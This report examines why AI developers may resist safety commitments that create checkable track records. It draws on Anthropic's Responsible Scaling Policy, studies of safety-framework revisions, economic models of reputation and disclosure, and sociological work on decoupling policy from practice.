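# Why AI developers may resist safety measures that create legible track records

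## What is a legible track record?

A legible track record is a set of statements specific enough to check, kept over time so that other people can compare them with what happened and see where a company or its leaders were wrong. Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish a good deal about safety, including policies, test results and promises to governments. A smaller part of this is specific enough to check, but much of it describes intentions in a way that leaves a reader two years later unable to tell whether the company carried them out. One view is that developers resist safety measures that would create a legible track record because of what the record would show.

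Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, made an early checkable promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy set out levels of danger and required safeguards for each (Anthropic, 2023). A model would reach the third level if, among other things, it passed half of a listed set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to protect its systems well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal it. If a model reached that level before the protections were in place, the company would pause. In a later statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The company kept the commitment in some form until February 2026.

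Three facts would be enough to determine whether Anthropic had kept its word: the model's score on the tasks, the state of the company's security that day, and whether training continued. An outsider who knew them would reach the same conclusion as Anthropic's chief executive. This is possible only when a record meets four conditions.

Someone has to make it beforehand. A company that sets its limit after seeing the results can always set it just above them.

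It also has to be unambiguous, and the 2023 policy is uneven on this. A model could also reach the third level if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Two honest people looking at the same test results are more likely to disagree about whether an increase is substantial than about whether a score is above half. Even the numerical threshold left some room for disagreement. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that by October 2024 it had replaced the listed tasks with others it thought better, and that the old wording left it unclear whether this required a change to the policy.

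The record has to stay unaltered, so that when a company revises a promise, readers can still see the old text as well as the new. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered the public versions of AI developers' safety policies and found nine files that a company had replaced at the same address or under the same version number. Most of the changes were trivial, such as correcting a misspelt surname. But Meta deleted a few words, which meant the policy no longer covered models that match the existing frontier without exceeding it, and still called the document version 1.1.

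Finally, people outside the group being judged must be able to read both the promise and the results in the record. A company may learn a great deal from a private log, but nobody else can use it to judge the company.

"Legible" in this sense comes from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which described how governments imposed family names, censuses and standard measures so that officials could understand a population from a distance. With AI developers, the public is the distant observer. Scott's complaint that simplifying things for such observers discards local knowledge still applies. An engineer at an AI company could object that a rule like "half the tasks" ignores everything else the engineer knows about the model.

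### Commitments, scorecards and forecast logs

Three instruments can produce a record of this kind, and they differ in whose mistakes they bring to light.

A commitment is a public, dated statement of what a company will or will not do under stated conditions. The pause commitment was one. When a commitment fails, the company is responsible, because it either broke its word or chose a bad limit. Individuals are responsible only for decisions the text assigns to them. From October 2024, for instance, Anthropic's policy allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve substitutes for safeguards that were not ready, so such an approval can be attributed to them.

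In a scorecard, an outside party rates companies on the same measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies. The median score was about 18%, a third of the 54% a company would have earned by copying the best existing practice on every point. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades companies regularly. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the graders concluded that the companies' policies "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Scorecards expose a company by comparing it with its rivals. A grader does not need the company's permission but often needs its help. When the institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated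 Anthropic's and xAI's policies as substantially implemented, it relied on the two companies' own survey answers.

A forecast log is a dated list of predictions with probabilities, which someone scores once the outcomes are known. It is the most personal of the three, since a prediction usually has an author. Anthropic's 2023 policy contains a forecast that the safeguards for the third level "may become relevant in the next year or two". The forecast has no probability or name attached, so neither outcome could have counted against anyone. If the chief executive had written "70% by September 2025", outsiders could have begun to measure one person's judgement.

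### Safety frameworks since 2023

Most of the evidence about commitments comes from safety frameworks, which are published policies on how developers will test models for severe risks and respond to the results. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic credited the group, then called ARC Evals, when it announced its framework in 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

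Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Zhu counted the same twelve in September 2026.

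Most of these policies deal with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) they differ in how they define thresholds, how often they require tests and how far the promised response goes. In METR's comparison of twelve policies, nine contained conditions for halting a release and eight contained conditions for halting development. All twelve covered accountability and how the company might change the policy.

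The Midas Project, a non-profit, logs edits to AI companies' policies on a public page called Watchtower, including edits the companies did not announce.

### Four ways to avoid a record

If developers do resist legible track records, anyone should be able to see it in their conduct. There are four behaviours to look for, and each defeats one of the four conditions.

A company can decline to create a record. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what the Seoul signatories have published, lists six that promised a framework but had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two more, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower. Declining to create a record is the easiest behaviour to detect when a company has promised to publish, but it is nearly invisible otherwise, because nobody keeps a list of the forecasts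 that executives chose not to write down.

Vague wording makes it harder to judge whether a company has kept a commitment, and Stelling and colleagues found some commitments too vague for readers to judge at all. One threshold in Google DeepMind's framework became vaguer over time. It originally referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024. The September 2025 version referred instead to "historical rates" and dropped the number. Companies can have a good reason to be vague, however. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the science of measuring these risks is young.

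Companies can also change the record before anyone can test it. Zhu's study is the most systematic evidence of this, but it needs careful interpretation. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. Someone who read only those explanations would have missed the change or its direction in 64% of cases. The figure was 70% for commitments that became weaker and 52% for those that became stronger.

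Most of that gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on how strictly one reads the companies' explanations, so it may not indicate concealment. If a company need only have mentioned the general class of commitment that changed, the proportions missed fall to 33% and 30%, a difference no greater than chance would produce. Language models did much of the coding, and no second human checked Zhu's judgements independently. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. A count of weakened promises also doesn't establish their timing, which is what matters for this behaviour, because a revision made a month before a model was due to reach a threshold is far more suspicious than one made in a quiet year.

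The last behaviour is restricting who sees the record. In December 2025 Anthropic produced a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet a new Californian law. By July 2026 it had reached its fourth version, with a list of what had changed each time. When Zhu looked for the three earlier versions, Anthropic had withdrawn them from the site that hosted them. Readers could see what the company said it had changed but could not check it against the earlier versions.

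### Five other explanations

This report tests whether leaders avoid records because they fear the records would show that they had been wrong. If so, resistance should be strongest where a record is clearest and most closely tied to a named person, even when keeping it takes almost no money or effort. At least five other explanations fit much of the same behaviour, so we need observations that would distinguish each of them from fear of exposure.

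Learning is the explanation that companies offer most readily. The technology is new, early rules turn out to be bad, and a sensible organisation replaces them. A company that is learning should be willing to publish its failures voluntarily, and it should tighten some rules as well as loosen others, since some early rules will prove too lax. Anthropic has met the first part of this test. In October 2024 it volunteered a list of places where it had fallen short of its policy, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. Frightened leaders would probably not have mentioned so short a delay. However, Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. On whether companies tighten rules as well as loosen them, the 75% in Zhu's figures is evidence against learning as a full explanation, although Google DeepMind and Meta both issued revisions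 in April 2026 that strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened.

Competition gives a company a reason to abandon promises that slow it down, even if it has no fear of embarrassment. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the Midas Project's findings, reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended dropping the pause commitment by saying the company could not bind itself alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead". If competition is the cause, a developer should drop the promises that slow it down, keep the records that do not, and readopt the promises once its rivals are under the same obligation. A developer that feared exposure would be unwilling to publish even a forecast log, which slows nobody down, and would also oppose a rule that bound every developer.

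Legal risk can look very much like fear of exposure, because both involve worry about how a document will read later, but the feared readers differ. A company worried about courts should become guarded when the law changes, and mainly in the documents the law covers. Anthropic's compliance framework fits that pattern. It appeared less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, and Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was not legally binding. Legal risk does less to explain why the voluntary policy then lost its pause commitment.

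Anthropic's recent share sale allows a cleaner test. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the company sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Public shareholders can sue a company whose statements misled them. If lawyers are the reason for caution, Anthropic's wording should grow more cautious from about that date, regardless of its leaders' past mistakes.

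Security is a good reason for withholding some things. A full description of how a company guards its models would help a thief, and in 2024 Anthropic described its planned protections only in outline for that reason. This explanation is more plausible when a company removes only operational detail, tells readers what kind of material is missing, and lets someone trustworthy see the full text. California law takes roughly this approach. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a guide for developers, a company may redact its published documents to protect security or trade secrets if it describes the nature of the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. Security does not easily explain withholding the date of a decision or the probability that an executive gave to an event. It is also a poor reason for taking down old versions of an already published document.

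The remaining explanation is a shortage of staff. Testing models and writing up the results takes skilled people away from other work, and a small firm may not have them, which could well explain some of the missing frameworks among the Seoul signatories. If staffing is the obstacle, we would expect companies to skip records that take a lot of work and keep those that take little, and rich companies to keep more than poor ones. The easiest record to produce is probably a redline, a copy of the new policy with every change marked, which ordinary software makes in seconds. Of the seven companies in Zhu's study that had issued numbered or dated revisions, only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. It did publish more than 14,000 words of explanation, but on the strict reading, a reader relying on them would have missed 58 of the 86 substantive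 changes. Microsoft, which has plenty of staff, explained its 2026 revision in 291 words. xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes, although a redline would have taken little work.

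## Why might a leader prefer to have no record?

When a rich company doesn't keep a record that would cost it almost nothing, fear of exposure becomes a more plausible explanation. But it isn't obvious why a leader would fear a record, since it could show that they were right, and knowing which predictions failed should help the company make better decisions. Economists and political scientists have suggested several reasons, mostly from thinking about ordinary firms and governments. These reasons lead to different predictions about which leaders will resist and which records they will resist most.

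### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was puzzled that organisations spend heavily on forecasts but seldom check their accuracy. He had tried to sell companies prediction markets, in which employees bet on matters such as sales or completion dates. In his 2011 Cato Unbound essay *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, he reported that managers usually accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate but still did not want them. He concluded that accuracy matters less to a leader's job than people like to think.

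A leader has to persuade people to join an organisation and work hard for it, and people do this more readily for someone impressive. A log of the leader's forecasts could spoil that impression. Large projects also depend on coalitions that take a long time to assemble, and leaders do not want a late change in a forecast to break them up. For example, the head of an AI company may have announced that a model will be safe to release in the spring, and hundreds of people may have arranged their work around that date. Hanson thought leaders often value a crowd of visible supporters above accurate feedback. Accurate forecasts can also reduce effort, because people work hardest when they are unsure whether they will meet a deadline.

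When a project fails, colleagues look for a scapegoat, and the manager's best defence is that nobody could have known. A dated warning from a respected colleague removes that defence. In *Heads In The Sand*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson added that a record may show what the manager could have done to reduce the risk. The manager's bosses rarely insist on keeping one. Hanson explained in *Fail Faster*, another Overcoming Bias post, that they were also in charge when the project failed, so they too prefer to call it bad luck.

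On this account, even a leader who expects to be right has a reason to avoid records, because a logged warning helps them little if the project succeeds and hurts them a lot if it fails.

Hanson's evidence is thin. Much of it is his own experience of selling something, and customers can have good reasons for declining. One reader commenting on a 2011 Econlib post by the economist Arnold Kling had tried betting markets at work after finding Hanson convincing, but dropped them because the better forecasts weren't worth the management time. Kling's post raised a more general objection. If accurate forecasts help a business, firms that take them seriously should drive out firms that don't. Hanson replied that managers could all be stuck trying to look impressive, because no single manager gains by stopping while the others continue, even if everyone would be better off if they all stopped.

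Kling's objection is weaker when the question is whether to publish, because a company can keep a forecast log private and still get most of its business benefit. Competition may push AI developers to score their predictions internally, but it gives them little reason to show outsiders the scores.

### What one prediction does to a reputation

Economists use the term "career concerns" for the way people's future job prospects affect what they do now. Models of career concerns help show when a fear of records is rational. In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmstrom (1999, first written in 1982) considered a manager who chooses investments and whose talent is uncertain. Talented managers' projects succeed more often, so each project is also a test of the manager. Success raises employers' opinion of the manager and failure lowers it, but the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities,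 is the opinion employers already held. A manager who dislikes risk therefore prefers not to take the test, and can say that there was nothing worth investing in, which nobody else can check. Holmstrom found that such managers dislike projects that would reveal their ability accurately and prefer projects where outside events could explain a failure.

The same reasoning applies to predictions. Suppose observers think a chief executive is good with probability 0.7. Good leaders call a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time and bad leaders 50% of the time. The executive publishes one prediction. The probability that it turns out right is

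0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71.

Good leaders account for 0.56 of the 0.71 probability of a hit, so after a hit observers should raise their estimate that the leader is good to 0.56 / 0.71, or 0.79. A miss has a probability of 0.29, of which good leaders account for 0.14, so after a miss the estimate should fall to 0.14 / 0.29, or 0.48. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the probabilities of a hit and a miss, is still 0.70.

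Now suppose the board replaces any leader it rates below 0.5. Without a record, the executive stays at 0.70 and keeps the job, whereas a record brings a 29% chance of dismissal. A hit would not offset that risk, because the executive is already above the threshold. A challenger whom observers rate at 0.4 has the opposite incentive. A hit raises the challenger to 0.52, above the threshold, and the challenger loses nothing with a miss, having no job to lose.

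| | Estimate without a record | Chance of a hit | Estimate after a hit | Estimate after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.70 | 71% | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Challenger | 0.40 | 62% | 0.52 | 0.21 |

Holmstrom similarly argued that managers whose employers undervalue them would take risks to prove themselves. So leaders do not generally dislike records. To resist one, a leader must either have a secure position to lose or know privately that they have performed badly. That knowledge is enough even when nobody is about to be dismissed. An incumbent with poor judgement will be right only half the time, and one who knows this should expect a published prediction to lower observers' estimate from 0.70 to 0.64 on average.

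The length of the record also matters. If the board judges after ten separate predictions instead of one, a good leader's risk of dismissal falls from 20% to about 3%, while a bad leader's rises from 50% to about 62%. A single dramatic promise is therefore much riskier for a good leader than a long forecast log, and refusing to keep the log is more suspicious than refusing to make the promise.

AI developers fit the prediction about challengers only loosely. Anthropic made its pause commitment when it was far smaller than its main rivals, and dropped it in the year its valuation passed a trillion dollars. But Mistral AI and Minimax, which were further behind, have not published the frameworks they promised. Competition also explains why Anthropic dropped its commitment about as well as career concerns do.

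### Safety in agreement

A leader who has to make predictions can reduce the risk to their reputation by predicting what everyone else predicts. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may copy one another's investments and ignore what they privately know. This is wasteful for society but can be sensible for a manager who wants to protect their reputation. In their model, better managers tend to receive similar information, so agreeing with others is a sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a published comment on the paper that herding does not usually need that assumption, so it could occur in a wider range of settings.

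If five chief executives all wrongly predict when their safeguards will be ready, none of them looks worse than the others. Leaders who worry about looking worse than their peers should mind a record less when every company keeps it in the same form, and should be most reluctant to be the only one giving a number. In *Fail Faster*, Hanson draws a comparison with cost accounting. If no other firm kept accounts, a manager who proposed them would seem to be accusing colleagues of theft, but now that every firm does, a manager who wanted to abolish them would look like a thief. An executive who refuses to keep a forecast log today might likewise accept one without complaint once it was normal.

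Employees also have reasons to agree with their bosses. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed how this can happen even when the boss wants honest work. The boss asks an employee to research a question but can check the answer only by comparing it with the boss's own rough estimate. If the boss rewards agreement, the employee does better by finding out what the boss thinks than by doing the research. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins modelled employees competing for promotion and found that yes-men appear when the boss starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterwards.

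Both conditions are easy to imagine at an AI company. Founders often have strong views about how dangerous their models are, and it may take years to learn whether a model could have helped someone build a weapon. A forecast log would help most with questions that can be settled within months, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by a given date. The company could then reward employees for accuracy instead of for agreeing with the founders.

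Prendergast's boss would welcome such a log, but Hanson argued in *Why Yes Men*, also on Overcoming Bias, that this boss is unrealistic. A boss who wanted independent estimates would hide their own opinion until the employees had answered, whereas most bosses with yes-men make their opinions clear. He suggested that these bosses have superiors too, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. A log of what the staff really expected would threaten a boss in that position.

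### Blame without credit

In the worked example, observers gave the executive as much credit for a hit as the evidence justified, but real audiences may be less fair. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to other people or join whichever side is winning. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between avoiding blame in anticipation of events and avoiding it in reaction to them, and declining to create a record is an example of the first.

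Some experimental evidence suggests that records bring more blame than credit. Moynihan and Nielsen, whose study The Mandarin covered in *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, gave elected officials data on the performance of public services. The officials became more willing to hold managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance. Suppose observers in the worked example did the same, leaving their estimate at 0.70 after a hit and lowering it to 0.48 after a miss. Publishing a prediction would then reduce the executive's expected rating to 0.64, so even a leader who was exactly as good as everyone thought, and who faced no risk of dismissal, would lose by keeping a record.

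Blame avoidance also leads to a prediction missing from Hanson's argument, that a leader who mainly fears blame might accept a strict commitment and still object to a log of personal forecasts. Weaver observed that politicians sometimes give up their discretion, even when using it could win them credit. A fixed rule offers protection because the leader can point to it when a decision is unpopular. If a safety framework requires a delay after a certain test result, the chief executive can tell angry investors that the policy left no choice.

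It is less clear how often blame avoidance decides what organisations do. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) studied six UK risk regulation systems, only three of which had come under substantial pressure to be more open. Organisations in those three responded in varied ways, and blame avoidance explained only part of the overall pattern.

Avoiding blame can also backfire. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people saw them as better leaders. This suggests that an AI executive could survive an honest record of mistakes. But the experiments tested what leaders say once a crisis has begun, not whether they would choose years earlier to give critics dated evidence. Leaders who overestimate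 the harm from blame will avoid records anyway.

### Should silence count as bad news?

So far, the executive without a record has kept a rating of 0.70. A serious objection to all of these theories is that observers should lower that rating, because a leader with nothing to hide would have published a record. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this argument in 1981, and economists call the result unravelling.

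Suppose an auditor privately grades AI companies' safeguards from 1 to 5, with every grade equally common. A company can publish its grade or say nothing, but it can't lie. If all the companies were silent, readers would assume that each had the average grade, 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Readers would then realise that the silent companies had grades between 1 and 3, with an average of 2, so the companies with a 3 would publish. The remaining companies would have an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish too. Only companies with a 1 would stay silent, and readers could infer their grade from their silence.

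Refusing a record would gain AI developers nothing if they faced readers like these, but unravelling requires readers to know that the company has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would change the share price without changing what the firm later earns. In models that grew out of this work, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so others can pretend to have none. Suppose half the companies in the example never had an audit. Readers would then value a silent company at about 2.6, because many silent companies would be average, and those with a 1 or a 2 could hide among them permanently.

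Forecasts are particularly easy to hide. Outsiders can't tell whether a chief executive never estimated the chance of a serious accident or wrote down 20% and kept it private. Test results are harder to hide once a company has promised to publish them, because readers then know the results should exist. This may be one reason a cautious company would avoid making that promise.

Unravelling can also stop when disclosure is costly. If publishing a grade cost a company the equivalent of 0.6 of a grade, companies with a 2 would not publish, since they would gain only 0.5 by distinguishing themselves from the 1s. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combined this problem with Dye's. In their model, each manager faces a disclosure cost that outsiders can only estimate, and having no information is equivalent to facing an infinite cost. They fitted the model to a sample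 of managers' earnings forecasts and found that the costs were high on average and varied considerably. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which older models without this variation could not explain.

The bad news in those forecasts is evidence that leaders don't always hide their failures. Security, legal risk and a shortage of staff can make disclosure harder, to varying degrees. An AI company knows its own difficulties much better than its readers do, so readers can't easily tell a company with a good reason for silence from one with something to hide.

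Even when silence should count as bad news, people may not treat it that way. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game where a sender chose whether to disclose private information and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. The expectations they reported were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback, so senders benefited from withholding bad news.

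The public seldom learns what a silent AI company knew, and when it does, it may be years later. Investors and regulators who deal with the same companies repeatedly have more chance to become sceptical, so silence should reduce their trust in a developer more than it reduces the public's.

Unravelling also works only if readers can trust what a company discloses. Hanson's *The Trouble With Track Records*, on Overcoming Bias, described signs that the main clearinghouse for stock analysts' recommendations had edited its history to make favoured analysts look better. If a developer could edit its own log in the same way, a good record would be weaker evidence, and an honest leader would have less reason to publish one.

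### Founders who control their companies

Most of these models are about people who can be dismissed, but some leaders can't be. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders cannot remove him. The answer in the worked example changes if we remove the dismissal threshold of 0.5. The average estimate stays at 0.70 whether or not the founder publishes, so a founder with no private bad news should then be indifferent to keeping a record.

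Other people can set their own standards for a leader, however. Hanson noted in *Why Yes Men* that chief executives still have to impress investors, customers and suppliers. Once these people are associated with a company, they want everyone else to think well of it too. An AI company also needs researchers who could work for a rival, and the goodwill of governments that could restrict its models. A founder who must soon raise several billion dollars may have almost as much to fear from missing a target as an executive with a hostile board.

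Financial rewards can also make a leader want a record. Holmstrom pointed out that managers become more willing to take risks if their rewards rise more and more steeply with their perceived talent. Founders' rewards often rise this way, so a founder may be glad to have a prediction on record if its success could persuade investors that the company is worth ten times as much.

Career models also leave out what a founder believes about the technology. A founder convinced that rivals would build dangerous systems more carelessly may think a bad score would help the wrong company win. He or she might then resist a scorecard as stubbornly as a founder afraid of losing a job.

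Founders may also want to protect themselves from bad news. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models organisations whose members get pleasure or distress from thinking about the future, and who therefore choose how to interpret and remember warnings. The result can be collective denial. A founder who has spent ten years on AI in the belief that it will turn out well may find a list of failed predictions painful even if nobody else reads it. This motive should make the founder avoid even private logs, whereas a founder who worried only about reputation would keep a private log to improve the company's decisions.

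## How can an organisation adopt a safety measure and not be judged by it?

A company can escape judgement even if none of its leaders worries about being wrong. Many people carry out a safety policy, and their habits can drift from the text without anyone deciding they should. Sociologists call it "decoupling" when an organisation adopts a formal policy but its daily work does not change. Most of their evidence comes from schools, government agencies and large corporations, but a few researchers have recently applied the idea to AI developers.

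### Rules that bring legitimacy

By the 1970s, researchers had found many organisations whose staff often broke the formal rules. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that such organisations kept adding rules because rules bring legitimacy. Governments, funders and courts expect a respectable organisation to have certain departments and procedures, and support those that do, whether or not the procedures improve the work.

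A rule written for everyone often suits a particular case badly. An organisation that refused the rule or openly admitted to ignoring it would lose support. It is easier to keep the rule as official policy and let staff do the work as they think best. Close inspection then becomes a threat, because aligning policy tightly with practice "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Meyer and Rowan predicted that such organisations would minimise inspection by both managers and outsiders, and would describe their goals in terms that are easy to meet, as hospitals do when they promise to treat patients but not to cure them.

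None of this requires dishonesty. Staff usually assume that their colleagues are competent and acting in good faith, and they often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. An inspection calls that assumption into question, so people may resent it even when they have nothing to hide. Outsiders often accept a credential without checking it because that is less trouble. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions the usual assumption that policymakers who promote a practice really want it. A government that mainly wants to announce that AI companies have safety frameworks has little reason to find out how well the frameworks work.

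Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders struggle to evaluate results. Customers can tell within days whether a new AI model writes good code, but almost nobody can tell whether its safeguards would stop an attack that has not happened. The theory therefore predicts that the same company will control performance closely and safety loosely. It also predicts that an organisation seeking legitimacy will publish many promises and keep inspectors away from the work, whereas a leader who feared exposure would avoid making promises.

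### Share buy-backs that companies announced but did not make

To measure decoupling, a researcher needs to know what many organisations promised and what they did. Share buy-backs provide this information. In a buy-back plan, a company's board authorises it to return cash to shareholders by buying up to a stated number of its own shares. Investors in the late 1980s wanted evidence that managers were not wasting money, and share prices usually rose when a company announced a plan. But the plan did not oblige the company to buy any shares.

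*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. The companies adopted 544 share buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. They left an average of 57% to 61% of the planned shares unbought, depending on which group of plans is counted.

Companies bought back fewer shares when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured this power by how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined since the chief executive took over, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies also bought back fewer shares if their directors had links to other companies that had not carried out their plans. Westphal and Zajac think directors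 learned through these links that a company could announce a plan and not carry it out.

The chief executive's power made only a small difference by itself. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with a company buying about 0.4 percentage points fewer of the available shares each year, compared with an average of 9%. Links to other companies mattered more. A company bought about 2 percentage points fewer a year if those companies had bought none of their available shares than if they had bought all of them. The two influences also strengthened each other.

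A company may have innocent reasons for not completing a buy-back, such as a price war or a lawsuit that uses up its cash. Westphal and Zajac replied that such events should be no more common at companies with powerful chief executives, so they would not produce this pattern. Some announcements may also have been deliberately misleading. Baker, Veit and Powell note in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that announcing a larger buy-back than the company expects to make is illegal, but that managers have a reason to do it because the share price is likely to rise.

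Investors could have compared the announcements with the purchases, but Westphal and Zajac found no sign that the market became more sceptical as unfulfilled plans accumulated. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), an earlier study of more than 400 companies over ten years, they had found that investors reacted favourably to plans linking executives' pay to long-term performance even when companies did not use them. Adopting such a plan also made more substantial reforms less likely. An empty safety framework could likewise be worse than none if it persuaded a government that it did not need to legislate.

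In an earlier study of pay plans, *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), Westphal and Zajac found that later adopters were more likely than early ones to be seeking legitimacy, and less likely to mean what they said. There is a faint parallel among AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave them 49% and 35% for governance. Microsoft and Amazon published later and scored 25% and 21%, although both are large companies with long experience of corporate governance. However, these scores measure what companies wrote, and companies with less capable models may face less pressure to be specific.

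### A test that nobody runs and a test that cannot stop a release

The companies in these studies failed to do what they had announced. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that another problem has become more common and more serious. As outsiders demand more accountability, organisations increasingly follow their policies, but the policies may not achieve their purpose. Bromley and Powell call this a gap between means and ends, to distinguish it from the gap between policy and practice found in the earlier studies.

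Suppose two AI developers have the same safety framework. Before releasing a model, each must test whether it could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and must hold it back if it answers more than half the questions correctly. Company A falls behind schedule and skips the test, but leaves the framework on its website. Company B runs the test before every release and publishes the score, but it tests a version trained to refuse dangerous questions. The model declines to answer nearly all of them and scores close to zero, so the test will never stop a release, however capable Company B's models become. Nobody has measured what the model can do for a user who gets around the refusals.

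An inspector could catch Company A by asking to see the results. Company B's record would be spotless and would meet all four conditions for legibility, since the company set a clear limit beforehand, left it unchanged and published every score. To find the problem, an outsider would have to ask what the model would have scored without the refusals.

Bromley and Powell expect gaps between means and ends where it is hard to tell whether an activity serves its goal. Such organisations become more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main purpose. AI developers do revise their frameworks often, and Zhu counted nine versions of Anthropic's. But a company that was learning quickly would also revise its policy often, so we can't tell from the number of versions whether a developer is learning or has a gap between means and ends.

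An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI risk management has drifted away from protecting the public, and that even well-run tests of a model cannot by themselves prevent harm once people are using it. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues separated what the framework's text requires from what it only encourages or allows, and concluded that it guarantees no protective measure. This kind of analysis can show the least a company must do under its framework, but the company may still do more.

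### What auditors check

Hiring an auditor may not solve the problem. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often cannot observe what they most want to know, such as whether a hospital gives good care. Instead, they check whether the hospital has a quality-control system and paperwork showing that staff used it. Organisations then rearrange their work to produce the paperwork. Power described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", a phrase that *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies to AI. Auditors and organisations have to negotiate what counts as evidence, and an organisation will prefer evidence it can supply.

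It is often unclear whether AI companies follow their own frameworks, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that outsiders check. The case for checking is strong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) discusses the work of Jonas Schuett, who has argued that pausing development costs so much that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially. A compliance review would probably catch Company A, but it would pass Company B unless the reviewers could also ask whether the test was any good. Power was interpreting changes in British public life, not measuring how often audits fail, so his argument is a reason to give reviewers that authority rather than to do without them.

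### What law schools did about their rankings

An outside ranking is harder to keep separate from daily work. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools, and the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed many of the people who run them. Most educators dislike such rankings but can't safely ignore them. According to Contexts' *Rating the Rankings*, a good result may bring staff bonuses, while a bad one leads to emergency meetings and fear of dismissal. In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland argued that law schools had been unable to protect their routines from the rankings, although Meyer and Rowan's theory would suggest that they could.

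Some of the changes schools made in response to the rankings raised their numbers without improving the education. Some schools moved applicants with weaker test scores into part-time programmes that the ranking did not count. Others shifted scholarship money from poorer students to those with high scores. The rankings also counted how many graduates had jobs, and for a time a job in a beauty salon counted as much as one at a law firm. When the reporting rules became stricter, schools looked for new ways around them.

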